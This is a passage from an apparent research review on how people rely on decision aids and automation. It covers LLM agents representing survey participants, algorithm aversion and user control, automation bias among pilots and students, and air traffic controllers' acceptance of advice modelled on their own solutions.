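On the new scenarios, agreement between agents and their participants ranged from almost none to taking the same side every time. Only one case paired strong support with strong opposition. But the agents' answers differed from the people's in consistent ways. People sometimes chose neither side, which the agents never did, and the agents gave "strong" answers more often. When the answer was a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale.

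The largest problems arose on topics the interviews had not covered, such as electric car charging. One scenario proposed slowing charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and an agent disagreed about it, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The people worried about needing their cars in a hurry, while the agents' answers focused on the benefits to the electricity grid.

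Corrections did not always carry over to new cases either. One participant opposed cheaper tariffs for households that struggle with their bills, and Fell updated the agent's description to record this. In a new scenario with such a tariff, the agent opposed it, but the participant was now neutral.

Agents matched their participants best on questions where most people agreed. On those questions, an agent could do well by giving an answer that suited almost anybody. No participant could have noticed this, because each saw only one agent.

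Fell calls the process that produced the participants' confidence an "overtrust engine". The participants had tested their agents on a handful of scenarios, and most tests ended well because Fell revised the agents that did badly. The Barnum effect may have made general answers seem personal. Participants were also pleased when an agent agreed with them, and they may have remembered these successes more than the failures. Fell suggests that the IKEA effect could have contributed to this, since people want something they helped make to perform well.

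Social desirability may also have played a part. One participant wanted the cheaper tariff to charge more at busy times, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that struggling households might find it hard to change when they use electricity. The participant then said that the agent had cleverly captured everything they wanted, although it had just contradicted them.

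An agent and a person can come to agree because the agent changes, because the person changes, or both. Another participant had objected to automatic control of household appliances but decided, after reading the agent's answer, that the real objection was to control by outsiders. The agent may have helped this person think more clearly. But the participants were supposed to check whether the agents represented their views, and they can't do that independently if the agents are also changing those views.

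Fell had no comparison group of people who received an agent they had not helped design, so it is unclear whether co-design raised the ratings. Almost all the participants already liked the first description, which the model wrote from their survey answers before they corrected anything. They might have been just as happy with an agent they never corrected.

The study also used only one model, although Fell notes that other researchers have found similar uniformity in the answers of many models. Few people have settled views on home energy, and a person may answer the same question differently a week later. Some of the mismatches may therefore reflect changes in people's answers. Fell accepts that the survey offers no stable standard for judging the agents.

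The participants rated their agents without having seen the agents' answers to the new scenarios, so they were not ignoring evidence of failure. They had seen a few successes and assumed that there would be more. Fell measured how well people felt their agents represented them, and nobody had to accept or reject any advice. Participants challenged some answers they disliked, and at the outset all of them preferred an agent that would act only with their permission. But many liked the idea of an agent partly because it would save them the bother of making energy decisions. Fell expects that users like these would fail to catch some bad recommendations.

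### An experiment on identifying birds

In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) measured acceptance of wrong advice. They showed 28 people 24 photographs of birds. An aid proposed a species for each one, and participants could answer that they agreed, disagreed or were not sure. The aid was right about 15 of the 24 (63%). The participants knew very little about birds, naming an average of 0.79 out of five in a test beforehand.

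Each participant used the aid in three conditions, with eight photographs in each. In the baseline condition, participants looked at the photograph, clicked a button and saw the aid's answer. In another condition, they first had to describe at least three features of the bird, such as the colour of a body part. In the remaining condition, they also described features, but the aid suggested which ones. The researchers had fixed every answer in advance, so the descriptions did not affect the answers, although an animation made it look as if the aid was processing them. The aid was equally accurate in all three conditions, so any difference in acceptance between them had to come from the users.

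Participants agreed with 76 of 224 answers in the baseline condition, 112 when they described the bird, and 108 when the aid also suggested features. The paper does not report how many of the 76 answers were right, so the first row of the table uses an estimate of about 45 right and 31 wrong, which fits both the total and the paper's regression results. As before, d′ measures discrimination, and c falls as users become more willing to accept advice.

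| | Right answers accepted (of 140) | Wrong answers accepted (of 84) | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 224) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 45 | about 31 | −0.13 | 0.40 | about 98 |
| User describes features | 71 | 41 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 114 |
| Aid also suggests features | 66 | 42 | −0.07 | 0.04 | 108 |

Discrimination was close to zero in every condition. Supplying features made people more willing to accept the aid's answers, whether right or wrong. The overreliance rate rose from roughly 37% to 49% and 50%. As in the earlier worked example, participants also made more correct decisions, but still fewer than the 140 they would have made by accepting every answer.

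The evidence that overall agreement rose is strong for such a small experiment (p < 0.001 for both conditions). The evidence is weaker for agreement with the aid's wrong answers. That increase was statistically significant when the aid suggested features (p = 0.038) but narrowly missed significance when it did not (p = 0.056).

A questionnaire would not have revealed most of this. Average agreement with the statement "I trusted the AI's suggestions" did not differ significantly between the baseline condition (3.43 out of 5) and the other two (3.64 and 3.75). Participants in those two conditions did feel much more that they and the aid had worked as a team. They also decided faster, in about 5.5 seconds instead of 7.5. The faster decisions don't necessarily indicate carelessness, because these participants had already studied the bird in order to describe it, and decision time was unrelated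 to how much they said they trusted the aid.

People who cannot identify birds have no way to catch the errors of an aid that does it for them. An ornithologist who described the same features might well have noticed that the proposed species did not fit. The researchers also never told participants whether an answer was right, so participants could not learn where the aid failed. The experiment was therefore not a fair test of the learning view. Its result is most relevant to users who rely on an aid because they can't do the task themselves, such as a general practitioner using a program that reads specialist scans.

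A second objection is that participants supplied information for one recommendation at a time, as a doctor does when typing a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic program, but did not help develop the aid. They also judged each recommendation immediately after contributing to it, so the experiment can't show whether the extra willingness would have lasted once they went back to using the aid without describing anything.

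The users may also have been reasonable. They believed that the aid used their descriptions as well as the photograph, and an aid with more information should normally give better answers. On this interpretation, they accepted more advice because the researchers had misled them about what it was based on. A designer could mislead users in the same way by asking for input that has little effect on the result.

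It is also hard to tell from the responses how much people relied on the aid. Participants answered "no" only five times in 672 trials, so nearly all the answers that Gomez and colleagues counted as rejections were "not sure". The answers also had no consequences for participants. If participants had had to name each bird, many who were unsure would probably have used the aid's suggestion, and the difference between the conditions might have been smaller.

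Whether taking part raises or lowers trust may depend on whether users can see the aid's errors. Few of these participants could tell when the aid had named the wrong species, whereas anybody can spot an unmarked face. This may be why Honeycutt and colleagues found the opposite effect, with people who corrected a face detector losing trust in it. The tasks also differed in that describing a bird lets users contribute before they see an answer, while correcting an output forces them to deal with the aid's mistakes. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving both tasks to experts and novices, then testing everyone on new cases.

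## The view that a say in the aid corrects underuse

The people who described the birds accepted more of the aid's mistakes, but they also got more birds right, because the aid was better at naming birds than they were. A more practical case for participation is that people often reject advice from aids that outperform them, so anything that makes them more willing to follow it should usually improve their decisions, even if they follow some bad advice too. On this view, having a say in a forecasting model helps a planner if it stops her from ignoring the model, even if she doesn't learn where it fails.

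Several large experiments that paid people for accuracy support this view. But most let people control an aid's output and gave them no part in developing it. The experiments also more often recorded whether people chose to use the aid than whether they accepted its errors.

### How often people reject good advice

Statistical formulas have beaten human forecasters for decades. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which reviewed 20 studies of forecasts on subjects such as students' grades and parole violations. Many professionals still don't use formulas. In a survey mentioned in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

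People do not seem to dislike algorithms from the start. In the 2015 experiments, most participants who knew nothing about an algorithm's performance chose it over their own forecasts. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had also seen it beat that forecaster. In six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

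If seeing errors makes people averse to an aid, participation could make the aversion worse. Someone who helps test an aid sees more of its mistakes than an ordinary user does, and the people who corrected Honeycutt's face detector ended up trusting it less. This third view therefore requires the feeling of control to outweigh the effect of seeing more mistakes.

Underuse also appears in recent experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an aircraft identification task. The West Point group rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, and both groups did so significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The paper calls this algorithm aversion, though some people may instead have been confident in their own answers.

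### Letting people change the forecasts

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it. Their participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model that used the same nine facts was available. The researchers told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid bonuses for accuracy.

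In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory made 20 forecasts each. One group had to choose in advance between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it. The two groups with some control were no better at forecasting, but they made smaller errors and earned more than the first group because more of them used the model.

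Study 2 tested how much control people needed. The researchers recruited 816 online workers and varied the size of the permitted change.

| Largest change allowed (percentiles) | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

The three groups that could make changes did not differ detectably in how often they chose the model (p = 0.81). People used only about half to two-thirds of their freedom to make changes.

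In both studies, people made their choice before they had used the model or learned how it performed. Study 3 therefore had 818 people make ten forecasts, learn how large their errors were, and then choose a method for ten more. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while the rest could adjust the forecasts, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and thought its errors were smaller relative to their own.

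This is better evidence about later reliance, because earlier control affected how people later used the same model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge a weakness, however. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how well they could forecast. The people with control did get that feedback, which may explain some of their respect for the model.

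Giving people control may not address a problem specific to algorithms, either. In a further experiment, the researchers offered some people another person's forecasts instead of a model's. The chance to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose them from 21% to 41% for the person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the model's. People apparently like being able to adjust a forecast, whether it comes from a person or a model.

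### Control too small to correct much

Moving every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 percentiles to about 15.5. Yet allowing participants to make changes of up to 2 percentiles persuaded about another fifth of them to use the model.

A tight limit on adjustments preserves nearly all of the model's accuracy, which is convenient for a manager with a good model and reluctant staff. In the second round of Study 3, people who adjusted the model within the 10-percentile limit missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the 18.2 for people who used it unchanged. People who adjusted it freely missed by 20.3, and people who ignored it missed by 24.5. Participants chose their own method, so differences between the groups may have affected these results, but most of the benefit seems to come from using the model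 at all.

The same result also raises a concern about overtrust. If people are equally willing to use a model whether or not their control could fix a serious error, a vendor could win acceptance for a bad model by giving users just as little control. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people might refuse a model much worse than the one they studied, but they did not test this. Some researchers think that even imaginary control could be enough. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) discuss this idea in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, but they gave their participants real influence because they did not want to deceive them.

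To benefit from control, people also have to intervene when the recommendations are poor. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and the chance to monitor and adjust the recommendations raised that preference by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and the accuracy of the final decisions fell.

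It is also unclear how well these results apply to decision aids in ordinary use. A person who cannot change the model's forecasts has handed the task over instead of taking advice on it. Study 1 included a fourth group that saw each of the model's forecasts and used them as they liked. Their forecasts were 8.2 percentiles away from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 in the group that faced the all-or-nothing choice, where people made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. The fourth group was also more accurate than that group.

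Much of the apparent aversion to algorithms may come from the traditional way of measuring it, which asks people to give up their own judgement entirely. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz replaced this measure in *Not So Averse After All*, their work on managers' forecasts. A doctor can nearly always overrule a program's diagnosis, so she already has the freedom that made Dietvorst's participants more willing to use an algorithm. It remains to ask whether a say in how the program is built adds anything to the effect of that freedom.

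### A say in how the aid is built

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared process control (a say in how the aid is built) with outcome control (the power to change its output) in experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. People who could choose the model's training algorithm became more willing to use the model, but people who could change its inputs did not. Having both kinds of control reduced aversion no more than having one.

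If people valued control because it let them improve the forecasts, they should have preferred two kinds of control to one. The result fits better with a desire for some influence, which a small amount can satisfy. That would also explain why Dietvorst's participants cared so little about how much they were allowed to change the forecasts.

However, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later account of the research with the same main title as Dietvorst's paper, Cheng reports that the attempt to reproduce the benefit of outcome control only partly succeeded, and notes problems of reproducibility. The effects of control may be less robust than the early experiments suggested, and information about an algorithm's past performance may have a strong influence of its own.

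Gubaydullina and colleagues reproduced the effect of outcome control. They asked 157 students in Germany to forecast a share price and offered them an algorithm that used four factors. Among students who had no influence over the algorithm, 44% chose it. Among those who could change each of its forecasts by up to €5, 69% chose it. A third group could decide how strongly the algorithm weighted one factor, market sentiment, and 58% of them chose it.

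The researchers conclude that input control has only a limited effect, but with about 52 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. A simple comparison of the proportions gives p ≈ 0.14 for the difference between input control and no control, and p ≈ 0.25 for that between input and output control. Input control might therefore have no effect, or it might work nearly as well as output control.

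Students in this experiment chose the algorithm before they had set anything, so effort spent building it, pride in the result or knowledge of how it worked cannot explain why more of them wanted it. They were responding to the prospect of influence. The same is true of participants in Dietvorst's first two studies, so those studies are poor evidence about someone who has spent six months on a design committee.

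A field experiment by Kawaguchi in a retail business, cited in Kornowicz and Thommes's *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), gives some support for input control. Workers were more receptive to an algorithm's advice when it took their own predictions into account. Perhaps people care more that the algorithm uses their judgement about the case than that they can pick variables from a list.

Users with process control can make the aid worse, as many of the forecasters studied by Lawrence and colleagues did when they chose their own model. Dietvorst's experiments avoided this problem by keeping the model fixed. The forecasters in Lawrence's study were more satisfied with their forecasts, but they did not rate their version of the system as noticeably easier to use or more useful.

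More detailed control can be worse still. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* tested three systems on Walmart sales data. One let users adjust parts of a forecast, such as its trend and its weekly and yearly cycles, and their adjustments did more harm overall than those made with the other two. The extra control did not please users either, as they were most satisfied with the system that revealed least about how it worked.

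### What people prefer and what they do

Even if all of this is true, participation may not change how much people rely on an aid. They may ask for a say in its development and enjoy having one, but treat its advice much as they would have otherwise.

Kornowicz and Thommes tested this with 216 people in the UK. Participants answered 20 questions about whether a patient had cardiovascular disease and 20 about whether the home team had won a football match, using 12 facts for each question. An AI system that used only six of those facts gave advice whenever it disagreed with a participant's first answer. 109 participants could choose whether an algorithm, an expert or both together would select the six facts. The other 107 had no choice and learned that one of these methods had been used.

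Whatever the labels, the AI used the same six facts and gave the same advice in every version. So any difference in reliance had to come from the participants, and their choice had no real influence on the aid.

People chose the combined method 48% of the time, the expert 32% and the algorithm 20%. But when the AI disagreed with them, they were about equally likely to switch to its answer whichever method they believed had produced it. Being able to choose the method made no significant difference either. The paper's estimates imply that it raised switching by about 3 percentage points, with a 95% range from roughly −4 to +9, so a small benefit is still possible.

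Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that their labels may have been too subtle. Participants could see which facts the AI used and judge whether these were sensible, so they may not have cared who had selected them. Choosing from a short menu also involves people very little. A cardiologist who had argued for including a particular blood test might have reacted differently.

Kornowicz and Thommes's result may be compatible with Dietvorst's. Everyone in their experiment could reject the AI's advice, so everyone already had outcome control, and Cheng and Chouldechova found that process control added nothing to outcome control. The two teams also measured different behaviour. Dietvorst's participants chose a model for a whole set of forecasts, with money at stake, which is a single decision about the aid in general. Kornowicz and Thommes recorded 2,669 decisions about particular pieces of advice.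 A person could adopt an aid and still overrule it every time it disagreed with her.

Other research has also found that people's opinions of advice don't always match how much they rely on it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI than to identical advice without that label, but the label affected neither their reliance nor their accuracy. It also cites research in which reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty while trust stayed the same. Kornowicz and Thommes mention an experiment by Rabinovitch and colleagues in which participants said they preferred a human adviser but used the algorithm's advice just as much.

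Participation might also help people understand an aid, but understanding seems a weak way to increase uptake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Some first saw charts of how a model used each piece of information. Among those who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of people who saw the charts chose it, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not check whether anyone had studied the charts.

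Attempts to reduce aversion have had modest success. *Interaction Context is Key*, which pooled 32 experiments, found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people interact with the algorithm had a larger effect, 0.55 standard deviations.

### When more reliance helps

Whether participation should raise reliance depends first on how the aid compares with its user. Suppose each question has two possible answers. Let A be the aid's accuracy and U the user's accuracy alone. Let D be the share of questions on which they disagree, and q the share of those disagreements in which the aid is right. Then

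A − U = D(2q − 1)

When the aid and the user agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. The aid is right in more than half of those cases exactly when it is more accurate than the user overall. Even a very accurate aid can be of little help to a user who is nearly as accurate.

The two tasks in Kornowicz and Thommes's study illustrate this. The acceptance rates in the table follow from the study's reported switching rates and final accuracy.

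| | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| User's first answer right | 63% | 46% |
| AI right | 65% | 60% |
| AI right when they disagreed | 53% | 69% |
| Right advice accepted | 54% | 38% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 54% | 37% |
| Final answer right when they disagreed | 50% | 46% |

Participants accepted right and wrong advice about equally often, so their discrimination was close to zero. In the football task, accepting all the advice would have made them right in 69% of disagreements instead of 46%. In the heart disease task, it would have gained them only 3 percentage points. Yet they followed the AI more often in the heart disease task, where its advice was less useful.

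If participation made such users 10 percentage points more willing to accept advice of every kind, they would get about 4 more of every 100 football disagreements right, but less than 1 more of every 100 disagreements about heart disease.

The harm done by each kind of mistake matters as well. When a user becomes more willing to accept all advice equally, the change helps only if

q × (harm of rejecting right advice) > (1 − q) × (harm of accepting wrong advice)

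For football, accepting more advice would do net harm only if following wrong advice were more than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. For heart disease, the threshold is about 1.13. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system, and its wrong advice affected their judgements. If convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one, average accuracy understates the harm of wrong advice to convict.

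These calculations assume that users cannot tell good advice from bad. That is less plausible when users have information the aid lacks, as when a sales planner hears of a competitor's price cut. Dietvorst's participants had no such information, because they saw the same nine facts that the model used.

Experienced staff can often tell which forecasts need revising. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites research at a British healthcare company where managers were good at choosing inaccurate statistical forecasts to revise, the reverse of what Sele and Chugunova found with online participants. Large adjustments improved the forecasts more often than small ones. In another study it cites, forecasters who knew the product were significantly more accurate, but knowing only the industry did not help.

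Limiting adjustments to 2 or 10 percentiles would block the large corrections that knowledgeable forecasters are best able to make, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information of their own. An organisation that invites its most knowledgeable staff to help develop an aid therefore chooses the people who have least to gain from accepting more of the aid's advice in all cases.

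## Does familiarity make people better at catching errors? Evidence from aviation

Experienced staff have less need to follow an aid's advice every time, as long as they notice when it is wrong. The learning view assumes that knowing the aid well helps them notice. Aviation is a good place to test this assumption because pilots and air traffic controllers train for years and use the same systems every day, and researchers can give them false information in a simulator without endangering anyone.

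Many of these studies recorded what people did, such as shutting down an engine because of a false warning, but hardly any of those people had helped design the equipment. The studies mainly show the effects of familiarity, and helping to design a system is only one way to become familiar with it.

### Pilots and the false fire warning

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could help confirm an engine fire, then triggered a false fire alert. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Wood (2004), in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, a review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, reports that 19 out of 20 experienced crews did so, although nothing else indicated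 a fire.

These pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their shutdowns therefore can't be defended as following a belief that an unnecessary shutdown is safer than an ignored fire.

According to Wood, some pilots also believed they had seen other information confirming the warning. Once they had decided to shut down an engine, the crews carefully checked that they had the correct one. Wood's explanation is that pilots save effort by matching a situation to a familiar pattern and then following the procedure for it. The shutdown procedure required them to check which engine they were stopping, but by then they had accepted that there was a fire.

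In the studies Wood reviewed, pilots made errors 55% of the time when the automation gave them incorrect information, even though correct information was available to check it against. They did better when more was at stake. For example, they were more likely to notice that the aircraft had not levelled off at the right altitude than a radio error while cruising. Some recognised that the automation was not doing what they expected but were still reluctant to correct it.

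These results show that experience does not reliably protect people from false information. They do not show that experience makes people worse at catching errors, because they include no comparison with less experienced pilots. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that earlier reviews found experience may reduce overreliance, although experienced users still show automation bias.

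Feeling responsible may matter as well as experience. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tried to make professional pilots feel accountable for their performance while they flew scenarios in which the automation failed. This had no significant effect on their errors, but pilots who felt accountable regardless of this attempt made fewer errors than the rest. That result is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Still, it suggests that people who helped to design an aid might watch it more closely because they feel responsible for it, even if they haven't learned where it fails.

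### When the right answer is on the screen

Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, ran an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. She describes it in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the danger zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond, and the other half worked without it.

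The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid worked properly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
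| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | no instructions |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance but led them into errors they would hardly ever have made without it. They missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

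If we count the students' correct responses to the other 88 events as accepting right advice, they accepted about 94% of it. The earlier formulas then give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −1.0. So the students were better at telling right advice from wrong than the people who identified birds, but also far more willing to accept advice of any kind. Unlike the bird novices, they could have seen that an instruction was wrong by looking at the gauges.

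On average, the students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. In this sense, at least, they trusted the aid less than it deserved, yet they still relied on it too much. Knowing that an aid makes mistakes, or even expecting more than it makes, is therefore not enough to catch them.

Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). This may be because awareness of an aid's failures helps, which would support the learning view, but it could equally be because students who checked the gauges caught more errors and so had more to report. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the tasks followed more of its wrong instructions, and this correlation was stronger (r = 0.66).

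Skitka's second experiment used the same kind of task to test several remedies on 144 students. Half of the sessions had one student and half had a pair, with the second student acting as co-pilot. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors this causes and how to avoid them. In half of the sessions, the word "Verify" appeared next to every instruction.

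Only the lesson about errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six on average, compared with 3.31 for those who learned that they must check and 3.84 for those who learned that they could. The second crew member and the "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. None of the remedies significantly reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not alert them.

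The lesson may have helped students catch wrong instructions because each instruction gave them something to check. When the aid gave no instruction, nothing prompted them to check, so they had to keep watching the gauges. If participation works similarly, it could help people reject bad advice without making them much better at noticing what the aid has left out.

The students had only brief practice before the test, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of long familiarity. Professionals may have learned checking habits that students lack, although the fire warning trials suggest that such habits often fail.

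### Why experts stop checking

An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) helps explain why people who know a system well can be poor at monitoring it. Participants did several flight tasks at once, one of which was automated, and had to notice when the automation failed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures.

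People become familiar with steady automation more easily because its past performance is a good guide to how it will perform. But once they learn that it usually works, they have less reason to keep watching it. People whose automation kept changing could not get into the habit of watching it less. According to Wood, people continued to monitor steady automation poorly even after a catastrophic failure.

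When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation was steady. So they could recognise failures, but missed them when they were busy with something else.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains complacency as a result of several tasks competing for a person's limited attention. A pilot who has to talk to a controller, plan a descent and watch a reliable autopilot will tend to take attention away from the autopilot, because the other tasks can't proceed without the pilot. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the pilot has no reason to stop doing this. Attention plays a similar role in automation bias, where people may fail to look at information that contradicts an aid, or look at it without taking it in.

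On this account, expertise offers only limited protection against complacency. Experts also have limited attention, and years of seeing a system work give them good reason to monitor it less. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

A simple formula separates the two ways in which familiarity can affect error detection. Let k be the share of an aid's outputs that a user checks, and s the share of errors that she recognises when she checks. If she checks right and wrong outputs equally often and never catches an error without checking, then

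share of errors caught = k × s

Suppose a new controller checks 80% of an aid's recommendations and recognises half the errors in those she checks. She catches 40% of all errors. A colleague who helped develop the aid knows far more about it and recognises 90% of the errors in the recommendations he checks. But he checks only 30% of the recommendations, so he catches 27% of all errors. He would have to check about 44% to catch as many as she does.

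Participation could therefore teach people to recognise errors, as the learning view claims, and also make them check less often, as the overtrust view claims. A test in which people have nothing to do but judge the aid's outputs would mostly measure how well they recognise errors. It could make participants look like excellent monitors even if they would stop checking during a normal shift.

Romeo and Conti cite earlier work that found automation bias even in people with only one task, so competition between tasks is not the whole explanation. The mental effort of checking seems to matter more than the number of tasks, and people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its output is hard to verify. This makes participation more likely to help, because a controller who knows which piece of information is most likely to expose a bad recommendation can check it with less effort and may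 do so more often.

### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it fails

Daily use does not necessarily teach people how a system works. Wood describes studies from 1989 to 1994 of pilots who used flight management systems, the computers that guide an aircraft along its planned route. The pilots were competent in normal situations, but gaps in their understanding appeared when something unusual happened and they had little time. They may also have been unaware of these gaps, and so unaware that they needed more training.

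In several incident reports that Wood examined, crews disconnected the autopilot after turbulence pushed the aircraft above its speed limit, and then strayed from their assigned altitude. Wood thinks that pilots who understood the automation better could probably have avoided flying manually and so stayed at the right altitude. In these cases, better knowledge would have reduced underreliance, because the crews gave up on automation that could still have helped them.

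In the crash of an Air India Airbus A320 at Bangalore, the automation behaved in a way that the crew did not expect, though it did not fail as such. They noticed too late to avoid hitting the ground. A pilot who had helped decide how the system should behave might have known what it would do. This is a plausible benefit of participation, though good training could provide the same knowledge.

Rehearsing emergencies is a different kind of preparation. Wood cites an analysis of 230 incident reports which found that how closely crews followed procedures depended on the type of malfunction. Emergencies had well-developed procedures that crews had often practised in a simulator. Lesser malfunctions had less clear procedures, so crews had to work out what to do, which took time and attention away from other tasks. But a practised response can do harm if the warning is false, as it was in the fire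 trials. Crews who have rehearsed engine fires many times may be less prepared to doubt the alarm. To learn when to doubt it, they would need to practise with false alarms too.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this idea outside aviation in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told it could be wrong. In a later test, those who had seen it fail checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. Participants who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but checking too little did not always lead to a mistake.

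The experiment therefore established that checking improved, but with so few participants it was unlikely to detect a moderate difference in how many people followed wrong advice. The result still gives some support to the learning view, because people who test an aid before its release also see it fail. It is less relevant to people who only attend design meetings, and it does not show how long the extra checking lasts once the aid has worked well for months.

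Research on training otherwise gives mixed results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, while Skitka's lesson reduced one form of it. These findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since students who took the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Regulators still rely on training. *Safety behaviours* (2021), guidance for pilots from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, recommends training that takes account of technology's strengths and limitations. That is sensible, but Skitka's results suggest that a general knowledge of limitations won't be enough when the aid fails to flag a problem.

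Clinicians face similar difficulties with diagnostic aids, although the correct answer is often harder for them to verify than a gauge reading.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic control provides evidence about advice that users shaped without knowing it. Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and a conflict is when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Some aids look for conflicts and suggest solutions. For example, the descent advisor described in the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. It first suggests changing speed or altitude, then a turn if those changes won't work.

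A conflict between aircraft may have several workable solutions, and air traffic controllers have their own preferences. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) studied strategic conformance, the match between an aid's strategy and the controller's. In simulations, they gave 16 professional controllers some advice based on each controller's own earlier solutions and some that did not match them. Controllers accepted the matching advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

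Yet the controllers rejected matching advice in 25% of cases, according to the follow-up study *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They believed the advice came from automation, but it consisted of their own solutions.

The follow-up considered two possible reasons why controllers sometimes rejected advice copied from their own solutions. They may be inconsistent, so that someone who would turn an aircraft left today might turn it right tomorrow. They may also be biased against advice from a machine, and might have accepted the same solution from a colleague. Telling controllers that the advice is based on their own work could make them accept it more often if bias is the main reason, but should matter less if inconsistency is.

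Unlike Honeycutt's and Gomez's participants, the controllers influenced the advice, but they did not know it. They therefore had no reason to feel ownership, justify their effort or reconsider how the aid worked, so the experiment helps isolate the effect of the match between aid and user. An aid that behaves like its user can gain acceptance even if the user feels no attachment to it.

The study measured acceptance, agreement and speed, so it does not show whether controllers would also accept more *wrong* advice if it resembled their own decisions. They might, because a recommendation that differs from what a controller would have done prompts her to look again, and an aid that copies her removes this prompt. The aid may also copy her mistakes. People and AI systems already shared many errors in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. An aid built from one person's past decisions would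 probably share more errors with that person than a general aid does, and she is least likely to catch those errors.

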